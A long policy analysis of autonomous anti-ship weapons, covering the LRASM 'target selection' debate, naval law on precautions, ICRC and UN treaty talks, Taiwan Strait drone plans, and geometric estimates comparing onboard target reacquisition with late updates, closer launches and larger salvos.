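Meanwhile, the administration defended the existing policy with a claim that Horowitz had called a myth. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon cited Directive 3000.09 to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is accurate only if selecting a target before launch counts as being in the loop.

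### The argument over LRASM

LRASM became the standard example in this debate after *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described a test off southern California in The New York Times. According to Markoff, pilots directed the missile at first, but it cut communication with them halfway to the target. "Alone, without human oversight, the missile decided which of three ships to attack," Markoff wrote. Most of the details match LRASM's first free flight in August 2013, although Markoff places the test in the autumn.

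Peter Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want restrictions on military robots. He raised the critics' main question with Markoff: "Are these human-designated targets? Or are these systems automatically deciding what is a ..." (reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*). The physicist Mark Gubrud, another critic, has argued roughly that a missile that determines on its own which ship fits its instructions is selecting a target, even if the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

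DARPA's programme manager, Artie Mabbett, described the same kind of test very differently, saying the missile attacked only the ship it had been told to attack. NAVAIR calls the guidance "semi-autonomous", which implies the same. If NAVAIR is using the word in the directive's sense, LRASM needed no senior review.

Markoff and Mabbett may agree on the facts. The team could have assigned one vessel as the target, perhaps identifying it by the imitation radar signal it was transmitting, and the software could then have worked out which of the three vessels matched. Markoff calls that last step a decision, while Mabbett sees it as following an instruction. Asaro's question has the same difficulty, because a machine can still have to determine which object is the target after a human has designated it.

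Outsiders would need to know what an order to LRASM contains to settle whether the missile is semi-autonomous. If officers must enter a recent position for one ship and a limit on the search, the label is reasonable. If they can enter just a class of ship and a large area, the missile has an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval unless one of the narrow exceptions applies. Published accounts mention a library of target types, which is consistent with either possibility. A library match establishes that a ship is a certain kind of destroyer, for example, but identifying it as Alpha takes more information, such as a recent position or a radar signal unique to that ship.

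The test is weak evidence for either side because it doesn't show what the missile would do if a similar vessel had taken the assigned one's place, the case that worries critics most. The Navy could test this cheaply with target barges, and would learn more than from another hit on the right ship.

### The law when the report is an hour old

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to take precautions against hitting the wrong target. The main treaty on precautions is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts many of the same duties as customary law. The protocol's detailed rules mostly concern harm to civilians on land. For operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths.

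The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that a group of lawyers and naval officers completed in 1994, isn't binding, but navies often refer to it. Under the manual, those who plan or carry out an attack must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than a military target is in the area. They must also do everything feasible, with the information they have, to limit the attack to military targets. The manual expressly applies these duties to missiles fired over the horizon.

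"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no maximum age for a report. An officer with an hour-old report of the target's position has to ask what could be done to improve it. If a patrol aircraft could supply a new one within ten minutes at little risk, firing without it would be hard to defend. If the enemy would probably shoot the aircraft down, firing on the old report is easier to justify, but only if the officer has good reason to expect the missile to reject other ships.

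Error rates matter legally as well as technically. In the earlier coastal example, a mediocre seeker without updates hit a wrong ship 79% of the time. An officer who knew that could hardly claim to be directing the attack at a particular warship. The same missile, launched with a recent target position on an empty sea, might raise no concern. A lawyer's general approval of the missile therefore can't settle whether a particular launch is lawful.

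Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. An officer can't do this once the link is down, so most precautions must then be taken before launch, by setting a short search, a strict standard for accepting a ship and an instruction to abort by default. Each of these reduces the chance of hitting Alpha, and the law gives no formula for the trade-off.

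All these duties fall on people. According to the Pentagon statement that NOTUS quoted, responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The 2023 directive also requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. If Bravo turns out to be neutral, a court would judge the commander on the information reasonably available at launch. An honest mistake after proper precautions is generally not a war crime, though Bravo's government could still demand compensation. A missile could therefore sink a neutral ship without anyone having committed a crime, which is one reason campaigners want rules about the weapons themselves.

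### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, called in 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone activates such a weapon, sensor information that fits a general "target profile" triggers the strike, so the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* groups this definition with the Pentagon's and Human Rights Watch's because all three are about selecting and engaging targets.

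The shared wording does not settle the anti-ship case, because how well the ICRC's description fits depends on the age of the position report. It fits poorly when a commander fires at Alpha with a fresh position, since the commander has chosen a specific target. It fits much better when the report is an hour old, because the missile will strike whatever matches the profile, even if the commander has a specific target in mind.

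The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use around civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

An anti-ship missile would easily pass some of these tests, because it attacks objects and a warship is military by nature. A search of 3,000 square kilometres of busy coastal water would probably fail the tests on area and civilian presence, while a short search in mid-ocean might pass. The requirement for human supervision is the hardest to meet, because onboard reacquisition is proposed for cases where the enemy has cut the link.

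Human Rights Watch (2023) also wants more than national policy. It says the 2023 directive shows that the Pentagon is serious about having rules for these weapons, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive is only department policy, and the 2026 order to rewrite it shows how quickly a president can reopen it.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

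Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They agreed in 2013 to hold expert discussions and in 2016 set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026. Tan names disagreement over definitions as a major reason for the slow progress.

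The group's recent drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Because of the word "identify", a treaty with that wording could cover an anti-ship missile that identifies its assigned ship by itself, even if a commander had selected the ship before launch. How governments interpreted the word would determine whether the treaty covered all homing missiles or only those that must tell several ships apart.

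The treaty's members held their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. It was scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without an agreement to begin treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず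 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement", Løvold reports. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armed forces were already using the technology. Their frustration is understandable, but even a non-binding text would be useful to navies if it made clear whether recognising an assigned ship counts as selecting it. Under the consensus rules, however, Russia, the United States or any other member can block that text too.

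## Do ocean distances make onboard reacquisition necessary?

Advocates of autonomous anti-ship weapons often use the war in Ukraine as evidence about a possible war over Taiwan. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have made some drones that can finish an attack alone. In the Pacific, flights would be longer and the targets would be moving ships, so advocates expect a greater need for onboard guidance.

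### The Pacific argument and its advocates

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (June 2024) urged the United States to invest in autonomous kamikaze drones for attacking ships. According to the paper, affordable drones with "relatively simple autonomy" could overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defences and damage an invasion fleet.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, described a similar idea the same month. "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape," he told The Washington Post, as the South China Morning Post reported. The aim was to give other American forces time to respond. Paparo said the capabilities were classified, so his remark is not evidence that the drones would find ships on their own. According to Brookings, he sees drones as only one part of modernising American forces in the region.

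An analyst quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Study* argued more directly for autonomy. The analyst said communications and targeting would be difficult near Taiwan, so kamikaze drones that don't have to request coordinates might work best. They could recognise an enemy ship and "make the decision on their own to go in and hit it".

Harvard's Belfer Center wrote that drones had become less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024 because of jamming and other defences. It expected China's defences to have a similar effect, making fully autonomous weapons more urgent. In June 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS called the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's drones. They wrote that jamming, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut this link. But distance and curvature block only direct radio links, and a satellite can relay the signal despite both.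 At sea, the argument therefore depends mainly on what an enemy can do to the satellites and their signals.

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, the most detailed plan, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) propose that Taiwan, rather than the United States, fill the strait with tens of thousands of drones, in four layers that begin about 80 kilometres from the coast. To pick out the most valuable ships in the outermost layer, Taiwan would need real-time tracks and long-range communications, which they think it shouldn't count on having. The weapons would instead attack any ship they came across, and would need only the fleet's general location, speed and heading.

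That goes well beyond reacquisition. Nobody locates a particular ship before launch, so the weapon has no particular ship to find again.

The plan also involves short flights over the ocean, so drones based on Taiwan avoid most of the problem that ocean distances are supposed to create. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 80 kilometres in 27 minutes, while an amphibious ship at 15 knots moves 12 kilometres. If the drone has a 20-kilometre swath and a fresh report of the ship's position, one pass covers 90% of the circle where the ship could be. From northern Luzon in the Philippines, which The Maritime Executive puts 400 miles (640 kilometres) from the fighting, the flight takes more than three and a half hours and one pass covers 13% of the circle. The attacker could probably do better than that, since the strait is narrow and the fleet's destination is obvious.

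The reasons for the plan are jamming and the number of drones. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine. At that rate, 10,000 drones attacking at once would need at least 30,000 people. This is a serious argument for autonomy, but it doesn't depend on the width of the strait.

Distance matters more to US forces because, as Pettyjohn and Campbell note, those outside Taiwan would need longer-ranged drones, which would cost more and therefore be fewer. CNAS suggested storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, because delivering them once it had begun would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport. It also warned that Washington would have to weigh this stockpiling against the geostrategic risk.

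The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that cheap, highly autonomous drones were repeatedly decisive in US Air Force simulations. A wargame can show how valuable such drones would be if they worked as its designers assumed, but not how often they would recognise the right ship. The simulated drones also depended on network links with each other.

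### What drones in Ukraine do alone

In a typical Ukrainian use of onboard guidance, the pilot finds a tank and marks it on the screen from perhaps a kilometre away. The software then keeps steering the drone towards the tank even if jamming breaks up the pilot's picture. At 100 km/h, the drone arrives 36 seconds later. A tank driving at 30 km/h moves 300 metres in that time and can stay in the camera's view throughout.

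The software in this case follows an object from one image to the next. It doesn't have to search for the object or confirm that it is the tank the pilot chose. After an hour without updates, a 30-knot ship may be 56 kilometres from its last known position, and the seeker starts with no ship in view. Success over the last kilometre is therefore weak evidence that a weapon can find a ship again.

Ukraine has less experience with weapons that search for targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy in which human oversight is still critical when drones engage targets. IISS's *UAVs* (2026) mentions claims that Ukraine's GOGOL-M drone can identify and attack targets alone, but finds few confirmed technical details. Bondar and Mande wrote in June 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a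 whole mission by itself, although Russia's V2U came closest.

Most of Ukraine's drones also fly short distances. Only about 30,000 of the roughly 4 million it makes each year are long-range, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*. The long-range drones mostly attack refineries, airfields and other fixed targets, which they can hit using coordinates alone. Ukraine's uncrewed boats do travel far to attack ships, but Clark describes people steering them by video at the end of the trip.

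Ukraine has also responded to jamming by improving its communication links. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* lists relay aircraft, satellite communications and mesh networks, in which drones pass messages to each other, alongside onboard autonomy. These measures worked well enough for CSIS to suggest that electronic warfare may be less decisive than some analysts predicted.

Advocates of onboard reacquisition can reasonably reply that Ukraine's satellite links survived partly because Russia did not destroy the commercial satellites they relied on. The Australian Army Research Centre expects both sides in a Pacific war to attack each other's satellites, and neither side could cover such a large area without satellites.

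A destroyer is also easier to recognise than a tank in some ways, because it is much larger and cannot hide under trees. But Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese militia vessels to surround an invasion fleet with radar reflectors, false radio signals and false heat sources. Recognising a ship among these decoys could be harder than following a tank that a pilot has marked.

### China's carrier problem

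China also has to find moving ships at long range. It has built ballistic missiles to attack American aircraft carriers, and *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) reports anti-ship versions in four missile families. The DF-26 can fly at least 3,000 kilometres and the DF-27 up to 8,000.

At these ranges, even a ballistic missile gives a ship time to move. A missile averaging 10,000 km/h takes 18 minutes to fly 3,000 kilometres, and in that time a carrier at 30 knots moves 17 kilometres. If the seeker can examine a patch of sea 10 kilometres in radius as the missile falls, it covers 36% of the circle where the carrier could be. This assumes that the carrier's exact position is known at launch. If the position report is already ten minutes old, the share falls to 15%.

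If an update in flight means the carrier's last known position is only six minutes old when the seeker starts searching, the carrier cannot have left the area it searches.

*So What?* (Caverley, 2025), a study of Taiwan's military value, divides China's kill chain into finding a carrier, fixing its position precisely enough to aim, and finishing it with a weapon. Satellites find and fix the carrier. In mid-2024, the US Space Force said China had more than 490 satellites capable of surveillance. Some detect a carrier's radars and radios, while others take optical or radar images. Two recent ones each stay above one part of the Earth and can continuously watch a third of its surface. A carrier can switch off its transmitters to hide from the satellites that detect them, but it generally needs radar to operate its aircraft.

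Caverley also quotes the head of the Space Force describing weapons that can receive new targeting data by satellite. This suggests that China relies at least partly on updates to deal with long flights.

Public evidence that the missiles work is limited. China has tested them in the desert against full-size models of American ships that move on rails, according to Army Recognition. A model on rails can't turn freely. After a 2019 exercise, Janes reported that some Western analysts were still sceptical because no test against a moving target at sea was publicly known. *The China Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Bookshelf* (Erickson, 2020) reports that China fired two types of anti-ship missile into the South China Sea in August 2020, and that Chinese sources later said the missiles had struck a moving target. If so, that was an important step, though it is unknown how recent the missiles'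 target data was or whether anyone tried to jam them.

#### How an enemy could break the chain

Caverley thinks China can keep detecting and locating ships in the western Pacific unless the United States attacks its satellites on a large scale. In 2020, however, the Pentagon wrote that China might not be able to get accurate data to its launchers in time to hit ships beyond the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Caverley cites this doubt but assumes a perfect command network to compare sensors and weapons, so the study doesn't resolve it.

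In a 2024 report that Asia Times summarises, Veerle Nouwens and colleagues at IISS argue that moving carriers remain far harder for China to hit than fixed targets. They think jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites could disrupt the sensors.

The disruption might only need to last minutes. If the newest position is 15 minutes old when the seeker starts looking, a search area 10 kilometres in radius covers only half the circle where the ship could be. For a shot from 3,000 kilometres, the United States could cause this delay by stopping the updates three minutes after launch. Decoys can also help by putting a recent but wrong position into the kill chain. Army Recognition describes decoys, jamming and dispersed ships as ways of fragmenting an opponent's kill chain rather than trying to destroy each part of it.

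China has substitutes for its satellites, but they have much less reach. According to Caverley, radar aircraft protected by air defences on the mainland could see 400 to 600 kilometres. Long-wave radars can detect ships much further away, but not precisely enough to aim at them. A Chinese warship could follow a carrier before a war starts and report its position for the first salvo, as Soviet ships once did. Later, China could use drones, bombers and civilian vessels.

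Caverley calculates that half of China's navy and paramilitary fleet, together with about 20,000 other vessels, could cover more than 27 million square kilometres with radar. That equals a circle about 20 kilometres in radius around each vessel. Many of the circles would overlap, and the crews would need working radios to report what they saw. Still, sinking so many small vessels would take an enormous number of weapons.

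Some Chinese researchers want the missiles to handle more of the targeting themselves. Asia Times describes a plan by Gao Tianyun and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology for attacking carrier groups 3,000 kilometres away. A scout missile would relay data to others flying low behind it, and the remaining missiles would adjust if the defenders shot the scout down. The missiles would still need links to each other, but over much shorter distances than a link to China.

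This would help missiles that can fly around and search, but it would do little for one already falling steeply. China's longest-ranged anti-ship missiles therefore depend heavily on tracking and updates, and better recognition software would not change that.

### Comparing the alternatives

A subsonic missile, for example, might have to hit a 30-knot warship 1,000 kilometres away. The report of the ship's position is 30 minutes old at launch, and the missile receives no updates. At 900 km/h, it arrives 97 minutes after the sensor measured the position. By then, the ship could be 90 kilometres from that position. The table shows how much each alternative would improve the search, assuming a 20-kilometre swath and one other ship for every 1,500 square kilometres, as in the earlier open-ocean example.

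| What changes | Radius of the circle | Covered in one pass | Other ships in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 km | 14% | 17 |
| Missile flies at 6,000 km/h | 37 km | 34% | 3 |
| Launch from 300 km | 46 km | 27% | 4 |
| Report 5 min old at launch | 66 km | 19% | 9 |
| Launch from 300 km with a 5-min-old report | 23 km | 53% | 1 |
| Update every 10 min, each 2 min old | 11 km | 96% | 0.3 |
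| One update 10 min before arrival, 2 min old | 11 km | 96% | 0.3 |
| Nine missiles flying abreast | 90 km | 100% | 17 |
| Seeker that never mistakes a ship | 90 km | 14% | 17 |

The last row is a problem for the Pacific argument. A missile with perfect recognition would not attack the wrong ship, but 86% of the time it would never come close enough to the right one to detect it. Searching the whole circle would take another 1,260 kilometres of flying while the ship kept moving.

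Faster weapons leave the ship less time to move. But even a 6,000 km/h missile doesn't shorten the 30 minutes lost before launch, which now make up three-quarters of the total delay. If the missile falls steeply and searches only a patch 10 kilometres in radius, it covers 7% of the circle instead of 34%. Caverley describes China's long-range ballistic missiles as more expensive and less numerous than its shorter-range weapons, so relying on faster weapons probably also means having fewer shots.

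**Firing from closer** nearly doubles the coverage without new technology, but it puts the launcher in danger. Caverley gives China's ship-launched YJ-18 missile a range of 537 kilometres, so an American destroyer within 300 kilometres of a Chinese one would be well within the missile's range. A submarine might get that close undetected, but it carries fewer missiles. If the enemy finds the launcher first, the navy may lose a crewed ship and all the missiles aboard.

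**A shorter delay before launch** helps less here than Filipoff's argument about slow decisions might suggest, because the flight takes 67 of the 97 minutes. It helps much more when the launcher is already close, raising coverage from 27% to 53%. Faster decisions may cost little money, but they leave officers less time to check for neutral ships. They also don't help if no sensor has seen the target recently.

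More tracking satellites would help every missile in the fleet, and a large constellation loses its value gradually as satellites are destroyed. If the enemy destroyed half of them and the rest were evenly spaced, the interval between updates would grow from 10 to 20 minutes and coverage would fall from 96% to 60%. With only a third left, coverage would be 42%. The costs are the satellites and the rockets to launch replacements. Caverley notes that China already has mobile launchers that can put small replacements into orbit quickly. However, a constellation can still fail all at once if the enemy disables its ground stations or jams the links to the missiles. The American satellites dedicated to tracking ships are also not yet in orbit.

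Drones could do some of the same work. According to CNAS, a 2020 RAND report proposed using hundreds of networked, low-cost drones to guide long-range missiles towards an invasion fleet. The drones would need autonomy to fly and share data, but people could still choose which ships to attack. If a drone mistook a ferry for a warship, someone might notice before a missile hit the ferry.

**A brief update late in flight** works as well as a regular stream, because only the newest position matters. Ten minutes before arrival, the missile is 150 kilometres from the target. If it flies low, the ship's own jammer can't reach it yet, though one on an aircraft could. The attacker needs a sensor that can see the ship at that moment and a link that works for a few seconds. This is probably the best value of all the options, but it depends on one message, and coverage is 14% again if that message doesn't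 get through.

**A larger salvo** can search the whole circle, but this takes nine missiles. Only the missile that finds the ship can attack it, unless data links guide the others there. The salvo also encounters all 17 other ships. If the seekers have a 5% chance of mistaking each one for the target, the chance of at least one attack on a wrong ship is more than half.

Allowing for defences and unreliable weapons, Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 kamikaze drones and 50 Harpoons without GPS or late updates could damage about ten ships of an invasion fleet close to Taiwan's coast. The drones alone would hit only two or three, which implies a success rate of 2 or 3% for the drones and about 14% for the Harpoons. Snake Island Institute's *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan* concludes that Chinese defences could destroy more than half of a wave of uncrewed boats and that Taiwan would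 need thousands of them.

Holding fire until someone has a current track avoids wasting a missile and most of the risk to neutral ships. How much the delay matters depends on what the enemy ship does in the meantime. A warship crossing the open ocean may be just as vulnerable six hours later. An amphibious ship that reaches Taiwan unloads its troops and goes back for more, and Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that hitting it on its first crossing does more good than hitting it later. Holding fire fails if the enemy can prevent tracking for the whole battle.

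A navy can combine these measures. Moving somewhat closer, acting on a fresher report and sending one late update would be more reliable together than any of them alone.

### Objections and replies

A long flight is no new reason to add AI for detecting ships, because anti-ship missiles have carried seekers for decades. In 1976, the first anti-ship Tomahawk found a target after a long search. But it was much worse at telling ships apart than at finding them, and better software could help with that.

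The case for AI is strongest in crowded seas or among decoys, and fairly weak in the middle of the ocean. Suppose a missile loses its updates 25 minutes before arrival and searches the whole circle where the ship could be. In the open-ocean example, that circle contains one other ship. Using the same model as before, cutting the seeker's rate of wrong acceptances from 20% to 5% raises the chance of hitting the right ship from 81% to 88%. In the coastal example, with 11 other ships, the same cut raises the chance from 35% to 69%.

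Price may also be a problem. CNAS expects simple autonomy to be affordable. The Diplomat (2025) argues that, against the Chinese navy, drones would need autonomous guidance and satellite links that resist jamming, and that these would raise costs far above the "cheap and plentiful" level. Both may be right, since a drone launched from Taiwan to fly 80 kilometres needs much less equipment than one launched from Luzon.

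Advocates can fairly say that a weapon able to find its assigned ship again doesn't need permission to attack others. Its programmers can give it one ship's radar signal, a small search area and a time limit. These limits work if the gap between updates is short. But in the 1,000-kilometre example, a missile restricted to searching within 10 kilometres of the ship's last known position covers only about 1% of the circle the ship could be in. A commander who fires anyway has a strong reason to loosen the limits. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for the outer layer drops them from the start, which may be acceptable in a strait full of invading ships but would be reckless in a shipping lane.

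A more basic objection is that onboard reacquisition depends on an initial report of the ship's location. An enemy who destroys the attacker's satellites before launch prevents that report as well as later updates. Reacquisition is therefore most useful when tracking works until launch and fails afterwards, as it might if the enemy jams the area around its fleet. It could still help without satellites if a scout sends one message before it is lost. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest using small underwater drones this way, to send a short signal with the fleet's location and direction.

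Some advocates add that rivals won't wait. Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in combat. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) warns that China could use drone swarms against ships. These threats are a good reason to experiment and improve defences, but they don't affect how old an American missile's target report is. The Belfer Center, despite its call for urgency, warned that the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, would fuel a security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and makes the other feel less safe.

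### Where there is no good alternative

Onboard reacquisition is hard to replace for subsonic missiles that lose updates about 11 to 27 minutes before arrival, or 160 to 400 kilometres from the target. If the gap is shorter, the ship is still within reach of a single pass, but if it is longer, a single pass covers less than half of the circle where the ship could be, however good the software is.

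Even within that range, onboard reacquisition is necessary only if the launcher can't safely move closer, no late update can reach the missile, and waiting would do serious harm. An attack on a heavily defended invasion fleet could easily meet all three conditions. A missile like LRASM would then have no reasonable chance of a hit without onboard reacquisition.

How much freedom the missile needs is a separate question that depends on shipping density. After 27 minutes, the circle contains about one other ship at the open-ocean density and 13 at the coastal density. In the open ocean, an older type of seeker might do. Near the coast, the missile needs very good recognition, or its commander must accept a high risk of hitting the wrong ship.

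A Tomahawk fired from 1,600 kilometres with no updates has no good way to attack, with or without AI. Neither does a slow drone flying from Luzon towards a warship free to go anywhere. At 180 km/h, the useful gap of 11 to 27 minutes covers only the last 32 to 80 kilometres of the drone's flight. These weapons need someone to track the ship for most of the way, and the longest-ranged ballistic missiles need this almost until they start to fall.

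The Pacific argument for onboard reacquisition therefore holds when contact is lost late in the flight. It is weakest at very long ranges, even though it sounds most convincing there. A navy that can fund only one improvement to its longest shots would gain more from getting a late update through to the weapon than from a better seeker.
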